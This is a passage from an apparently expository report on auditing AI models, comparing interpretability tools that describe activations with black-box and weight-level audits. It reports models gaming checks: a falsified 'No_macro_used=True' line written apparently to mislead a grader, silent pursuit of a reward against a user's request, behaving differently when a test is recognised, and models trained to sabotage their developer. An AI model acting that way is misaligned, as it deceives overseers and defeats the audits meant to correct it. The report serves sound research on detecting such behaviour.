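In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum before calling the calculator. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than one method alone, although both results came from the same company's tools.

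Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task during training that the model had to complete without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing about either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reproduce this finding.

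A reader of the published example can see that the line is false, but the claim about why the model wrote it rests on the activations. To check that claim, an outsider would need the model's weights and the tool trained to read its activations, and Anthropic has published neither. It did release the training code and versions of the tool for open models, so other researchers can check how well the method works on other models.

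Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar claim by intervention, but on Opus 4.6 and a toy task. A user asked for an odd number, while the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the model's activations, converted the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it had before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind, which supports the reading of those activations. However, the researchers also report that the original behaviour depends on small details of the set-up and apparently cannot be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface, so an outsider would not see the behaviour that the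 internal evidence explains.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, which makes the test less informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests by describing its activations at 50 random points in each answer. They flagged an answer if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being evaluated.

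They flagged more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it might be taking a test. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. False alarms alone could produce a 5% rate, because one in every thousand descriptions would be enough to flag about 5% of answers.

Nobody can directly check what the model recognised, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. On six evaluations, it rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something related to recognising tests, but its percentages are not probabilities. In one evaluation, where the model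 has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's output stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the tool detected one. The researchers think the 50 points they used often missed the relevant part of a long answer.

### The case for giving auditors the weights

The strongest arguments for wider access do not depend on interpreting a model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues point out that a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. An auditor with access to the gradients can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models were first computed on open models.

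An auditor with the weights can also attack the activations directly. Good behaviour under such attacks gives more assurance than good behaviour on a list of prompts. Finally, the auditor can train the model a little further. Researchers have used a small number of examples to restore dangerous abilities that developers had tried to remove. This matters if the weights might leak or if customers can train the model themselves.

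The results of these methods are easy to check. If an attack makes a model write instructions for a crime, anyone can confirm it by reading the instructions, even if people disagree about how the model produced them.

Casper and colleagues' argument for interpretability tools is harder to assess. They imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Conversations without pandering are weak evidence that it doesn't, since it might pander in the next one. They argue that the evidence would be stronger if a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. But another classifier might succeed where the first failed. Even if one did succeed, the model might encode the user's politics without that affecting its answers.

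Developers worry that wider access will lead to leaks of their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or send their tests to the developer's servers without copying the weights. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system. They consider access to the internals necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

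*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and examines when more is necessary. One advantage of black-box tests is that the same test works on systems with very different internals. An auditor who relies on a model's internals must show both that the model has a fault and that the tool used to examine the internals is accurate.

The natural language autoencoder shows how hard it can be to confirm an explanation. Its descriptions contain false statements about the text the model is reading, at a substantial rate that did not fall with more training. For example, its description of a passage on Korean history included a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several points in the text were also more reliable. But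 the researchers could establish this only for statements about the text, which they could check against the text itself. They had no such record of what the model was "thinking", which is what an auditor most wants to know.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Most of this evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted, because those are the only flaws for which they know the right answer. Good results on planted flaws carry over only to similar ones. Liu and Yang's language model found planted flaws in 69 of 72 audits, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. That interval applies only to the three kinds of flaw they planted, such as risk estimates that are too low for one group of patients. A short program written to look for those three kinds found every flaw, which suggests how much it helps to know what to look for.

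The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might not cause such a change. Among their models, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type to 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which type most resembles a future model with a fault.

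An audit's success also depends on how well the model hides. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher correctly identified all five within two hours from records of their behaviour, without examining their internals. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over about 2,100 conversations per model obscured the incriminating examples. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The result suggests that this kind of audit can catch careless saboteurs, but leaves open whether it would catch a careful one.

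In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that arose by themselves. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, looked for surprising answers, and edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked about a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

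They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predicting agents from three companies, and after an AI system spent a night trying to improve how the agents used each tool. The tools improved some answers and worsened others. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

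The same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviours, so this is a serious reason not to rely on those games. But it applies only to reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents patch or steer the model, because an agent that could intervene might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also told the agents which cause to consider. By contrast, when Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, nobody had a cause to propose until the researchers read the descriptions of its activations.
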